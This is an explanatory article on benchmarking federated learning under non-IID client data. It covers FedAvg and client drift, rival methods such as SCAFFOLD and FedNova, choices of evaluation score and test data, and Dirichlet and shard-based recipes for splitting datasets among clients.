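# Testing federated learning under non-IID data: how to vary severity and report results across datasets

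## Federated learning and the problem of unequal clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions who hold them. These data holders, called clients, send updates to the model, but never the data themselves, to a central server that coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where typed messages and photographs would help to improve the software but are often too private or too bulky to collect. Clients can also be hospitals or banks. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division between "cross-device" federations, with huge numbers of phones or sensors that hold little data and often drop out, and "cross-silo" federations of a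 few institutions with plenty of data and reliable connections.

Most theory of distributed training assumes that each machine works on a random sample of the whole dataset, so that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID). This assumption fails in most real federations, because a phone holds one person's photographs and a hospital's scans come from its own patients and scanner. Such non-IID data slow training and often make the final model worse.

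### One round of FedAvg

Nearly every method in this field is a modification of Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed. Suppose there are $K$ clients, that client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and that all clients together hold $n$. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s examples. The aim is to minimise

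$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),$$

which is simply the average loss over all the examples, as if someone had pooled them. FedAvg works towards this in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server picks a random share $C$ of the clients, the set $S_t$, and sends each of them the current global model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small downhill step per batch of $B$ examples. It makes $E$ passes over its data, the local epochs, and ends with its own model $w_{t+1}^{k}$.
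3. The clients send these models back, and the server averages them, giving each a weight in proportion to its amount of data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

Three chosen clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples therefore get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, $T$.

The original pseudocode divides by $n$, the total over all clients, which is correct only when every client takes part. With 10 of 100 equal clients in a round, dividing by $n$ would shrink the averaged weights to a tenth of their correct size. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, sum over the chosen clients only, as above. Another correct version picks clients with probability proportional to their data and then takes a plain average. Code that picks clients this way and also weights the average by data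 size counts the data twice.

A client takes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps per round. In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, 100 clients held 600 images each, with $C=0.1$, $E=5$ and $B=10$. Ten clients trained in each round, each taking 300 steps before the next average. The algorithm is designed to take many local steps between averages because phones compute quickly and upload slowly.

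### Client drift

In the same experiment, the model reached 99% test accuracy in 20 rounds when the researchers split the images among clients at random, but needed 229 when most clients had images of only two digits. More importantly, extra local work helped only on the random split. When each client used its full dataset as one batch, going from one local step per round to five cut the number of rounds from 626 to 179 on the random split but raised it from 483 to 1,000 on the two-digit split.

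Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this mechanism client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. Every client starts the round from the same model, but each local step moves its copy towards the parameters that suit its own data. The average of these local models may not be in the direction of the best shared model.

An example with two clients and one parameter $w$ shows how differences between clients can pull FedAvg away from the best shared model. The clients hold equal amounts of data and have losses $F_1(w)=\tfrac12 w^2$ and $F_2(w)=2(w-10)^2$. Client 1's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and client 2's at $w=10$, but client 2's rises four times as steeply, so the average loss is lowest at $w=8$. Suppose both clients take part in every round of FedAvg, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1. With one local step per round, the model settles at 8. With five steps it settles at about 6.9, and with twenty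 at about 5.3, where the average loss is 29 instead of 20. In the limit of many local steps, each client reaches its own optimum and the server averages 0 and 10 to get 5. More rounds do not help, because the model has already stopped moving.

A smaller learning rate helps but slows convergence. At 0.01, five local steps bring the model to 7.9, but each round closes only about 12% of the remaining distance, compared with 67% before. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this tradeoff, in which FedAvg must take smaller steps to limit drift and therefore converges slowly. They proved that the slowdown remains even when all clients take part and the gradients have no sampling noise. Drift can therefore appear in an experiment as either a worse final model or slower convergence to a good one, depending on the learning rate and when the experimenter stops. Recent theory separates these two effects.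 *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) deals with the error that remains once the model settles, and *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) splits that error into parts due to noisy gradients and differences between clients.

FedAvg can also miss the optimum when clients do unequal amounts of work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved this for clients whose losses have the same shape and differ only in where their minimum lies. If the two minima are again at 0 and 10, with equal weights, the right answer is 5. FedAvg finds it when both clients take the same number of steps, but ends near 7.5 if client 2 takes three times as many, perhaps because its processor is faster. Unequal datasets have the same effect, since a client with three times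 the data takes three times as many steps in the same number of epochs. With 100 and 300 examples, the pooled optimum is 7.5, but FedAvg ends at about 9 because the larger client's data count once in the weights and again in the steps.

Real networks have millions of parameters and no such simple minima, and the evidence of drift in them is less direct. In *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Li, He and Song (2021) trained an image classifier across ten unequal clients and plotted its internal representations of test images before and after one client's local training. Images of the same class lay further apart afterward. The plot illustrates drift but does not measure it, since it covers only one client on one dataset.

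### The ways in which clients differ

Client $k$'s data follow a joint distribution $P_k(x,y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, which factors as $P_k(y)P_k(x\mid y)$ or as $P_k(x)P_k(y\mid x)$. The standard terms for skew describe which of these factors changes from client to client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) sets out the scheme that most later work follows.

- **Label skew**: $P(y)$ differs. Kangaroos live in Australia and in zoos, so photo collections from different regions contain different animals. To study this, *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) assembled 736,005 Flickr photographs of 41 kinds of mammal and sorted them by the region in their geotags.
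- **Feature skew**: $P(x)$ differs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Two people who write the same word use different slants and stroke widths. The neighbouring case, in which $P(x\mid y)$ differs, covers parked cars that have snow on them in one part of a country and not in another. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues put both under the single heading of attribute skew.
- **Concept shift**: $P(y\mid x)$ differs, so the same input has different right answers. After the same few words, people in different regions go on to type different next words.
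- **Quantity skew**: the amount of data differs. McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays a client, 1,146 in all. Many roles have only a few lines and a few have a great many.
- **Skew in time or place**: the distribution depends on when or where the data arise. Phones usually train at night, when they are charging and on wi-fi, so the clients available at any given hour come mostly from one band of longitude.

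These categories overlap. By Bayes' theorem, clients with different $P(y)$ and the same $P(x\mid y)$ must also have different $P(y\mid x)$. For example, if a blurred photograph is equally likely to come from a cat or a dog, the probability that it shows a cat is 0.9 at a client with 90% cats and 0.1 at a client with 10% cats. Both clients label cats the same way, but models that have learned their own client's label frequencies will still classify the photograph differently. True concept shift is harder because no single model can be right for every client without some knowledge of the client. *Advances and Open Problems* suggests that some form of personalisation may then be essential.

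Research on non-IID data covers some kinds of skew much more than others. In the 235 papers that Jimenez, Solans and colleagues surveyed, label skew accounts for 43% of cases, quantity skew for 34%, attribute skew for 12%, and skew across time or place for only 5%. A claim that a method "handles non-IID data" very often means that it handles label skew.

Unequal clients do not always slow training. On the Shakespeare data, FedAvg reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds when each client held one role's lines, and in 192 when the researchers shuffled the lines and divided them evenly among clients. They conjecture that the few roles with long parts made local training especially useful.

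### What the main competitors change

Six modifications of FedAvg often appear in comparisons. Three change local training, two change the server's averaging, and one changes how clients are chosen.

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduces **FedProx**, which adds a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$ to each client's loss to keep the local model $w$ near the global model $w_t$. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow clients.

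SCAFFOLD keeps running estimates of the direction each client tends to move, $c_k$, and of the average direction, $c$. It adds $c-c_k$ to every local step. This roughly doubles the traffic, and each client has to store its $c_k$ between rounds, which is awkward for phones that may take part only once.

**MOON** (Li, He and Song) adds a term to the local loss that pulls the client's internal representation of each input towards the global model's and away from that of the client's previous model.

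**FedNova**, from Wang and colleagues, divides each client's update by its number of local steps before averaging, which removes the bias from unequal work. When all clients take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so testing on a split that gives every client the same number of examples, with the same $E$ and $B$, won't reveal a difference between them.

*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) introduces **FedAvgM**, which adds momentum at the server. The global model moves by the latest average update plus a decaying sum of earlier ones.

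*Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2020) presents **Power-of-Choice**, which draws a set of candidate clients, computes each one's loss under the current global model, and trains the clients with the highest loss. Cho and colleagues show that this speeds up convergence but can leave a permanent error, because the selected clients are no longer a representative sample.

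### The question a severity test asks

Each of these methods was introduced with experiments in which it beat FedAvg, usually on one or two arrangements of unequal clients. In a severity test, the experimenter divides a public dataset among simulated clients several times, from nearly identical clients to extremely different ones, and trains every method on every division. The experimenter can then see how much performance each method loses as the clients become less alike, and whether the ranking of the methods changes.

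Unequal clients can reduce accuracy sharply, and the loss differs between methods. Hsu and colleagues varied the inequality among 100 clients on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With five clients per round and one local epoch, FedAvg fell to around 35% accuracy as the clients approached one class each, while FedAvgM stayed above 75%. The same kind of network reached 86% on pooled data. A test confined to mild inequality would have missed most of these differences. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on six datasets and likewise found that performance suffers mainly when the differences between clients are extreme.

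Li, Diao and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on nine datasets and found that none was best in all cases. Rankings can change between datasets even when the method for dividing the data stays the same. In experiments by Li, He and Song, SCAFFOLD reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg 66.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, SCAFFOLD reached 52.5% and FedAvg 64.5%.

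"Robustness" here means robustness to unequal data. Security researchers also use the word for resistance to attackers, such as clients who send corrupted updates to sabotage the model. A method can be robust in one sense but not the other. The two problems are related because many defences against attackers assume that honest clients send similar updates, and treat unusual ones as suspect. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that when clients' data differ severely, honest updates can also look like outliers, which makes malicious ones harder to find.

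## Deciding which model is scored, and on whose data

A severity curve plots a score against the inequality between clients, so its meaning depends on the score. Before training starts, the experimenter has to choose which model to test and whose data to test it on. Most published work uses one of four combinations:

- **Global score**: the shared model's accuracy on one test set that contains every class, usually in equal numbers.
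- **Local score of the global model**: the shared model's accuracy on each client's own test data, averaged over clients.
- **Personalised score**: the accuracy of each client's adapted model on that client's own test data, averaged over clients. The simplest way to adapt the global model is fine-tuning, in which the client trains it for a few more epochs on local data.
- **Newcomer score**: accuracy on the data of clients who took no part in training.

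The first two are closely related. Suppose client $k$ has $n_k$ test examples and the global model gets a share $A_k$ of them right. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025) uses the weighted average $\sum_k n_kA_k/\sum_k n_k$. This is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples, so it equals the model's accuracy on the clients' pooled test sets. A plain average gives every client the same weight. If the model is right on 80% of one client's 900 images and 40% of another's 100, the weighted average is 76% and the plain average is 60%.

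### Why skew can lower one score and raise another

If a client holds only cats and dogs from a ten-class dataset, a random guess among the classes present is right 50% of the time, compared with 10% on the full dataset. Limiting the classes also raises a trained model's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4.4% each. If it guesses again until its answer is cat or dog, it will be right 60/(60 + 4.4), or 93%, of the time. Its accuracy rises by 33 points although it is no better at telling cats from dogs. Fine-tuning on a two-class client's data teaches the model to predict only those two classes.

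Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained FedAvg for 100 rounds with 100 clients, all participating in every round, once on an IID split and once with two classes per client. They made the personalised models by training the global model for five more local epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

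| Model | Test data | IID | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | All clients' pooled | 64.83 | 31.05 |
| Global | Each client's own | 64.83 | 31.05 |
| Personalised | Each client's own | 58.83 | 87.96 |
| Personalised | All clients' pooled | 59.07 | 17.48 |
| Local-only | Each client's own | 36.15 | 85.71 |
| Local-only | All clients' pooled | 36.19 | 16.98 |

Skew halved the global score and raised the personalised score by 29 points. The personalised models scored 17.5% on the pooled data. Two classes make up about a fifth of that data, so 88% accuracy on those classes alone would give 17.6%. The models therefore got almost nothing right on the other eight classes. On the clients' own data, personalised federated training beat local-only training by 23 points on the IID split but by only 2 on the skewed one.

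The margin over local-only training is therefore more informative than the personalised score itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning*, report both at several levels of skew. Like most researchers, they set the skew with a Dirichlet draw, a random way of sharing out the classes. Its concentration parameter, alpha, is small when clients are very unequal (at 0.1 most clients have only a few classes in quantity) and large when they are nearly alike. Their method, FedDecomp, splits each layer of the network into a shared part and a smaller private part. On CIFAR-10, with 40 clients and every model scored on the clients' own data, the accuracies in percent were:

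| | alpha = 0.1 | alpha = 0.5 | alpha = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg's global model | 60.39 | 60.41 | 60.91 |
| Local-only | 81.91 | 60.15 | 52.24 |
| FedDecomp | 85.47 | 72.78 | 69.09 |
| FedDecomp's margin over local-only | 3.56 | 12.63 | 16.85 |

FedDecomp's accuracy rises as the clients become less alike, but the benefit of joining the federation shrinks from 17 points to under 4. On CIFAR-100 the benefit falls from 24 points to 16, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it stays at about 19 or 20.

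Some interpretations of severity results overlook that clients' local tasks can get easier as skew increases. *FedBABU* (2021) noted that the gap between the global and the personalised model on clients' own data widens with skew, and suggested that local tasks are easier when clients have fewer classes and more examples of each. *FedPPA* (2025) reports that its personalised method improves as the data become more skewed, with a lead of nearly 25 points over its rivals on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.01, and calls this strong robustness. Some of its clients had only one or two classes. The lead over rivals is evidence for the method, but easier local tasks would raise accuracy anyway.

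### Where personalised training overtakes global training

In *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design*, Morafah, Wang and Lin (2023) compared FedAvg's global model, the same model after each client had fine-tuned it, and local-only training, across a range of alphas and local epochs. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a tenth of which took part in each of 100 rounds, and averaged the results of three runs.

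Fine-tuning performed better than the global model at low alpha and worse at high alpha. The crossover was at an alpha of about 0.3 with one or five local epochs and about 0.5 with ten or twenty. It rose because extra local epochs hurt the global model and, up to a point, helped fine-tuning. When the researchers instead gave each client a fixed share of the classes, fine-tuning performed better until clients held about 80% of the classes, or 90% with twenty epochs.

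At alpha = 0.05, local-only training was competitive with both kinds of federated learning, and they concluded that neither had much to offer there. Yet they recommend testing personalised methods at alpha values from 0.01 to 0.3. At the low end of that range, a personalised method can score well and still give clients little reason to take part.

By their definitions, the global model is also scored on the server's whole test set and the fine-tuned models on local test data, so part of the crossing comes from the difference in test data. Wu and colleagues scored every model on the same local data and found a related boundary, between local-only training and FedAvg, in a similar place. The two tie at about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and cross somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

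Whether personalisation beats FedAvg depends as much on the personalised method as on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 at alpha = 0.5, Wu and colleagues found that FedAvg, at 32.8%, beat four of the nine personalised methods they ran and lost to the other five, the best of which reached 46.0%. No single alpha can therefore mark the point at which personalisation starts to beat FedAvg for all methods.

The newest check also accounts for the computing, memory and communication that personalising uses. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compared six depths of personalisation, from the unchanged global model to fine-tuning every layer, at alphas from 0.01 to 10. It subtracted a penalty for these resources from each client's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all classes equally. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.05 with no penalty,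 53% of clients did best with deep personalisation. At alpha = 0.5 with the heaviest penalty, every client did best with the global model. With a moderate penalty, and averaged over alphas from 0.1 to 1, the global model was best for 62% of clients on CIFAR-100 and 55% on a set of heart recordings.

This supports the general direction of what Morafah and colleagues found, but here the boundary depends on the task and the price of computing as well as on alpha. The study is small, with 20 clients and only five rounds of federated training. Choosing each client's best depth after seeing the scores also biases the comparison in favor of tailoring, yet one well-chosen depth for all clients came within 6.5% of the tailored result.

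### How the test data are drawn

"Each client's own data" can mean at least three things. *FedKPer* (2026) splits the data among clients, then holds out 20% of each client's share for testing. Wu and colleagues gave each client 100 test images in the same class proportions as its 500 training images. Morafah and colleagues gave each client all available test images from the classes in its training data, regardless of the proportions of those classes.

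The mix of classes in the test data can reverse a ranking. Suppose a client trains on 475 cats and 25 dogs. A model that always answers "cat" scores 95% on test data with the same mix, but 50% on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A model that is right on 80% of each species scores 80% on both, so it ranks lower on the first test set and higher on the second. Small test sets add noise. A matched set of 100 images would have five dogs, so accuracy on dogs could move only in steps of 20 points. Morafah and colleagues showed that the average for the same fine-tuned models shifted when they used different fractions of the local test data, and they advise using all of it.

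Testing on matched data favours models that lean towards a client's common classes. This is appropriate if the client's future data will resemble its past data, but not if new classes will appear. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for the second case in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*. When they lowered alpha from 0.3 to 0.1, three recent personalised methods gained accuracy on clients' own data but lost accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of every class. They therefore score each client's model separately on the client's own data, on all classes, on classes that are rare at that client, and on classes missing from its data. This protocol suits their own method, which treats all classes as equally likely. The scores on rare and missing classes matter little if a client's future data will contain only its common classes.

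Scoring on a global test set also means predicting who will use the model. Where there is no separate test set, researchers can combine the clients' test sets, as *Evaluation and comparison of federated learning algorithms for Human Activity Recognition* (2022) does for smartphone motion data. A global test set is the natural place to compare with a centralised baseline. In the same field, *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) reports 0.81 for the global model on a global test set, 0.08 below centralised training. But the model's eventual users may resemble neither the pooled clients nor a balanced test set. In *Beyond Non-IID*, Xie, Su and Mi (2026) give the example of volunteers from a narrow demographic group who train a model for a much broader public. In one of their experiments, the target users need only two of the ten classes that the clients hold.

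Some papers merge local and global accuracy into one number. *FedKPer* averages them, and Hussaini and colleagues add them. In the two-class split above, the average is 52.7% for the personalised models and 31.1% for the global model, so the personalised models look much better even though they have almost lost the ability to recognise eight classes. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids hiding this loss.

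### Clients who arrive after training

A model can do well on new data from the clients that trained it and badly on data from other clients. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two gaps. The *out-of-sample gap* is the extra loss on new data from participating clients, compared with their training data. The *participation gap* is the further loss on data from clients that never took part, so measuring it requires excluding some clients from training.

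Morafah and colleagues kept 20% of clients out of training, then had each of these newcomers fine-tune the trained model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuned FedAvg scored 64.2% for newcomers, compared with 69.3% for participants in the main experiment. On CIFAR-100, it scored 37.1% for newcomers and 49.0% for participants. All ten methods did worse for newcomers on CIFAR-100, including IFCA, which groups clients with similar data and dropped from 46.7% to 14.8%. The CIFAR-100 newcomer results come from only four of 20 clients, and training on fewer clients may explain part of the drop.

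In both settings, the best method for participants was also the best for newcomers. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a method that did best on most participating hospitals' scans also did best on unseen datasets. The rest of the ranking can differ between the two groups, as IFCA ranked lower for newcomers than for participants.

A test on newcomers, clients held out of the initial training, depends on what they receive before scoring. *FedDAG* (2026) trains 80 clients for 80 rounds, then adds 20 newcomers and assigns them to groups of similar clients. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) also leaves out 20% of clients, but tests its baselines on them without fine-tuning. A score after fine-tuning partly reflects the newcomer's own labelled data, so it should be reported with a local-only baseline, a model trained on that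 data alone.

Zhao (2026), in *After the Federation*, makes that comparison client by client. Gain is a newcomer's accuracy with help from the federation minus its accuracy from local training, and harm is the share of newcomers with negative gain. In one study of 300 people's face photographs, the average gain was 9.7 points, but 19.7% of newcomers were worse off. On motion-sensor data, Zhao tested a method that adapts the global model to a newcomer's unlabelled data, and compared it with the unadapted global model instead of local training. Average accuracy changed by only 0.05 points, but half the newcomers did worse.

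Zhao also shows that such gains can be inflated by choosing each newcomer's best model with the same labels later used to score it. On a breast cancer dataset, the average gain was 23.0 points with the same labels and -0.1 points with separate labels for choosing and scoring.

### Why the average hides the worst-off clients

Average accuracy can fall only slightly while a few clients lose most of theirs. *HERO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that reports both the average and the *bottom-10% accuracy*, which is the mean accuracy of the lowest-scoring tenth of clients (at least one client). The benchmark covers federated continual learning, in which new classes keep arriving during training, and it sets label skew separately from the order in which clients encounter the classes.

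Across ten methods on CIFAR-100, lowering alpha from 100 to 0.1 cut average accuracy by 7.4 points and accuracy for the bottom 10% of clients by 11.4 points. Putting the classes in a different order at each client cut them by 8.6 and 8.2 points. Label skew thus hurt the weakest clients most, while the change of order hurt clients about equally. Methods also rank differently on the two measures. FedCBDR averaged 47.5% over all nine settings against TagFed's 47.2%, but in each method's worst setting, the bottom 10% of clients scored 31.9% with FedCBDR and 35.9% with TagFed. Forgetting earlier classes adds to these losses, so they may be smaller in an ordinary federation.

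Morafah and colleagues use the standard deviation of clients' accuracies instead. In their CIFAR-10 comparison of personalised methods, the standard deviation was 8.1 points for fine-tuned FedAvg and 12.8 for LG-FedAvg, which shares only part of the model. A standard deviation means little without the average, since a method that scores 20% for every client has a standard deviation of zero. *Clust-PSI-PFL* reports each client's distance from perfect accuracy, but the mean of those distances is one minus the plain average accuracy, and their standard deviation equals that of the accuracies.

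Lin and colleagues apply the idea within each client as well. They take each client's lowest score across its own data, its rare classes and its unseen classes, then look at the clients where this minimum is lowest. This measure is severe, and the question remains whether those clients will ever need the unseen classes.

Bottom-10% accuracy is biased downward because ranking clients by a noisy score picks out the unlucky ones. Suppose 100 clients all have a true accuracy of 60% and 100 test images each. By chance alone, their measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the lowest ten would average about 51%. With 1,000 images each, the lowest ten would average about 57%. If test sets shrink as the split becomes more unequal, the worst clients will appear to lose accuracy even when the model is equally accurate for every client. Giving each client the same number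 of test images at every severity level removes this effect.

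## How to split a dataset into unequal clients

A partition recipe divides one dataset among $K$ clients, and usually one number sets how unequal the clients are. Many papers give little more than that number, as in "Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1". At least three recipes match that description, and software libraries implement the same recipe differently. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues found some kind of Dirichlet split in 27% of the papers they surveyed, and Dang and colleagues report that it remains one of the most common choices. The recipes below assume a training set of $n$ examples in $N$ classes.

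### A fixed number of classes per client

McMahan and colleagues made their two-digit MNIST clients with shards:

1. Sort the examples by label.
2. Cut the sorted list into $sK$ shards of equal size.
3. Deal $s$ shards at random to each client.

With 100 clients and $s=2$, this gives 200 shards of 300 images. All clients hold the same amount of data. A smaller $s$ means more skew. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) still uses this recipe and notes that each client has at most $s$ classes. Some have fewer, because two shards can come from the same class. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and two shards each, this happens to about one client in ten. If the shard size does not divide the class sizes evenly, as on MNIST, some shards contain two classes and a client can have more than $s$ classes.

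Li, Diao and colleagues use a version they call #C = k, which fixes the number of classes exactly:

1. Assign $k$ different classes at random to each client.
2. Divide each class's examples equally among the clients that hold it.

Here the client sizes vary. With ten clients on CIFAR-10 and $k=2$ classes per client, a client that shares neither of its classes gets 10,000 images, while one that shares each class with two others gets 3,333. If every class were drawn at random, a class that no client drew would be missing from training. With ten clients and $k=1$, each class would have a 35% chance of this. The code published with *NIID-Bench* (Diao and Li, 2021) prevents it by giving client $i$ class $i$ mod $N$ first and drawing only the other $k-1$ classes at random.

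The word "pathological" is ambiguous in this literature. Hsu and colleagues use it for McMahan's two-shard split, while Jimenez and colleagues use it for clients with a single class.

Both recipes change severity by whole classes, so the levels are coarse. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (2025) uses a finer setting, in which $p$% of a client's data come from one dominant class and the rest come evenly from the others. With ten classes, $p=10$ gives the IID split, and $p=0$ leaves the client with no examples of its "dominant" class.

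FedArtML, a Python library for splitting datasets, can also assign a chosen percentage of the data to clients by class and the rest at random. For the by-class portion, its code divides the number of classes by the number of clients, rounds down, and gives each client that many classes. The last client also gets any classes left over. With 100 clients and ten classes, the number rounds down to zero, so the last client gets the entire by-class portion. At a setting of 50%, that client would hold half the dataset.

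### Drawing each client's class mix

A Dirichlet distribution produces random proportions that add up to one, and takes one positive parameter for each proportion. Hsu and colleagues use it to draw a class mix for each client:

1. Choose a central class mix $p$, normally that of the whole dataset.
2. For each client $k$, draw its own mix $q_k\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$.
3. Give the client a fixed number of examples, $m$, of which about $m\,q_{k,c}$ come from class $c$.

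"Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification" splits CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. It draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, with $p$ set to be uniform over the 10 classes. Each client ends up with one class as $\alpha$ falls towards zero, and every client's mix approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows.

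A common variant draws $q_k$ from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$, replacing $p$ with a vector of ones. If $p$ is uniform, its entries are $1/N$, so Hsu's $\alpha$ must be $N$ times the variant's to give the same distribution. Hsu's $\alpha = 1$ therefore corresponds to $0.1$ in the variant on CIFAR-10 and $0.01$ on CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues describe drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$, which fits both versions.

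The two versions also differ when the dataset itself is unbalanced. If 90% of a set of scans show healthy patients, clients average 90% healthy scans in Hsu's version but 50% in the variant, so the variant soon runs out of scans of sick patients.

Flower's *InnerDirichletPartitioner* implements the variant. The user sets the size of every client, and the code draws a class mix for each one. It assigns examples one at a time, choosing a client at random and then a class from that client's mix. The partitioner also accepts a separate alpha for each class, so a user can reproduce Hsu's version by passing in $\alpha p$.

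### Sharing out each class

The other widespread Dirichlet recipe divides classes among clients instead of drawing a mix for each client. Yurochkin and colleagues used it in a 2019 paper, with alpha set to 0.5, and Li and colleagues adopted it for NIID-Bench:

1. For each class $c$, draw $p_c\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$, with one entry per client.
2. Shuffle the examples of class $c$ and cut them into $K$ pieces in those proportions.
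3. Give piece $k$ to client $k$.

As alpha falls towards zero, all the examples of each class go to a single client. With 100 clients and ten classes, at least 90 clients would then have no data.

Researchers sometimes confuse these methods. *FedAgain* (2026) splits classes this way but credits the method to Hsu and colleagues. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) follows the steps correctly but treats a Dirichlet parameter of 1 as IID sampling. With ten clients and a parameter of 1, a client's share of any class averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The split approaches IID only as the parameter grows very large.

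### The same draws under both recipes

Suppose 300 images fall equally into classes A, B and C, and there are three clients. Three draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ round to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). Hsu's recipe makes such draws at alpha = 1.5 and uses each as one client's class mix, while the class-by-class recipe makes them at alpha = 0.5 and uses each to divide one class among the clients.

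| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class mix per client (Hsu)** | | | | |
| Client 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Client 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Client 3 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Images needed | 140 | 90 | 70 | 300 |
| **Each class shared out** | | | | |
| Client 1 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 140 |
| Client 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Client 3 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Images used | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

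Hsu's recipe keeps client sizes equal but needs 140 images of class A when only 100 exist. A split that uses the whole dataset will almost always run short of some class. *When to Trust Aggregated Gradients* (2023) fills the gap from classes that still have images. If the clients fill up in order, client 3 gets the last 20 images of A, its 40 of B, and the leftover 10 of B and 30 of C, so its mix is 20/50/30 instead of 60/40/0. Refilling weakens the skew, mostly for the clients that come last. Using only part of the dataset reduces the problem because it leaves spare images to draw from.

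The class-by-class recipe uses every image exactly once, but client 1 ends up with twice as many images as client 3.

### Why sharing out classes also makes client sizes unequal

The size differences in the example follow from the recipe. Client $k$'s share of class $c$, $p_{c,k}$, has mean $1/K$ and variance

$$\frac{K-1}{K^2(K\alpha+1)}.$$

If each class has $M$ examples, the client holds $n_k=M\sum_c p_{c,k}$ of them. The draws for the $N$ classes are independent, so their variances add. The client's size then has mean $MN/K$ and variance $M^2N(K-1)/\big(K^2(K\alpha+1)\big)$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation:

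$$\mathrm{CV}=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{N(K\alpha+1)}}.$$

| alpha | 10 clients, 10 classes | 100 clients, 10 classes | 10 clients, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.22 | 0.29 |

With ten clients on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, the average client has 5,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 3,350. A "label skew" sweep with this recipe therefore also varies client sizes, much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Some methods are very sensitive to unequal client sizes. When Li and colleagues varied only the client sizes on CIFAR-10, FedNova fell to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, while FedAvg kept 72%.

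To separate the effect of client size from that of class mix, an experimenter can keep the client sizes from the class-by-class split but fill each client with random examples. Any accuracy that a method loses on this control, compared with an equal IID split, comes from the unequal sizes. Alternatively, the experimenter can fix the client sizes and draw a class mix for each client, so that only the class mix varies.

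Readers can't tell from a split's name whether its clients are the same size. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 with unequal client sizes, but also lists 3,125 images for each of its 16 clients. A published table of image counts by client and class would show which is correct. Diao and Li's code writes these counts to its log.

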